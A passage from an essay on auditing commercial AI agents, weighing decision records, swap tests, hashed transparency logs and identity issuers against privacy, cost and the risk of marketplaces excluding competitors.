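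Group size matters too, since some preferences appear only in populations of thousands. Running thousands of agents through many bookings would be expensive. Simulating them from recorded choices, as researchers did for the naming game, works when the choice is between two words. But a travel agent's history contains prices, complaints and conversations, so the simulation would have to leave out much of what might matter.

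A company needs access to competitors' agents to test how its own agents will behave with them. A marketplace that hosts many companies' agents could run these tests more easily. It could repeat them after a major model update, since a change to one popular model might change the convention for everyone.

### Objections: privacy, cost and control

The most serious objection to decision records is that they would expose private information about the people agents serve. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of someone looking for a flight. Visiting an airline's website reveals little about the traveller, but their instructions to an agent might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview they want to hide from their employer. If several services can link an agent's activities, they might assemble a detailed picture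 of its user.

A decision record makes this worse, because it also contains the options that the user's agent rejected. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a transparency log hold only a hash of each record, while the content stays elsewhere under stricter control. They also suggest that agents use a different identifier with each service, and encrypt the number that links the records so that only an auditor can read it. Flanagan adds that a service can check whether an agent has authority without necessarily learning who granted it.

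These protections are useful but incomplete. Even a hash shows that something happened at a certain time, and the links between records can show how many parties took part. If the content is easy to guess, an outsider can hash likely guesses and look for a match, unless the software adds a random string before hashing. Hashing also conflicts with swap tests, because an auditor can't replay a booking from its hash. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the replay file encrypted for a limited period and open it only for a complaint or an approved audit.

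Most of the methods needn't be expensive if companies match them to the stakes. If a company replayed one in every thousand bookings 40 times, the model would make about 4% more choices. A full record makes sense for a 600-euro booking but not for the five-cent payments common on Base, where a company could keep short records and examine a random sample. Nipu and colleagues' scores need very little computing, although the checks that supply them could cost much more. A-Trust has to run a language model on every message.

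Small operators would feel these costs most. If a marketplace demanded full records from everyone, some honest agents might move to channels with no records at all. Otsuka and colleagues give a similar warning about strict identity rules. The marketplace could avoid some of this by supplying the gateway and storage itself, but it would then hold sensitive data about all its competitors and customers.

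One objection is that whoever issues identities or keeps the records could exclude agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and never sees an advertisement threatens some existing businesses. A marketplace that earns money from advertising could use an identity requirement to keep such agents out.

Neither proposed framework requires a central authority. Sharif allows companies, commercial services and public bodies to issue identities. Kühlewind and Birkholz let different organisations store the records, run the transparency log and carry out the audit, and they recommend using more than one log if a deployment must withstand any one of them being compromised. Dividing these tasks among separate organisations would also make it harder for one operator to rewrite the evidence.

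Even with many issuers, someone must still decide which ones to accept. Travel agents might settle on the issuer with the most familiar name, or a few large marketplaces might decide for everyone. A public list of accepted issuers, with published reasons for each exclusion and a right of appeal, would at least let people see and challenge those decisions.
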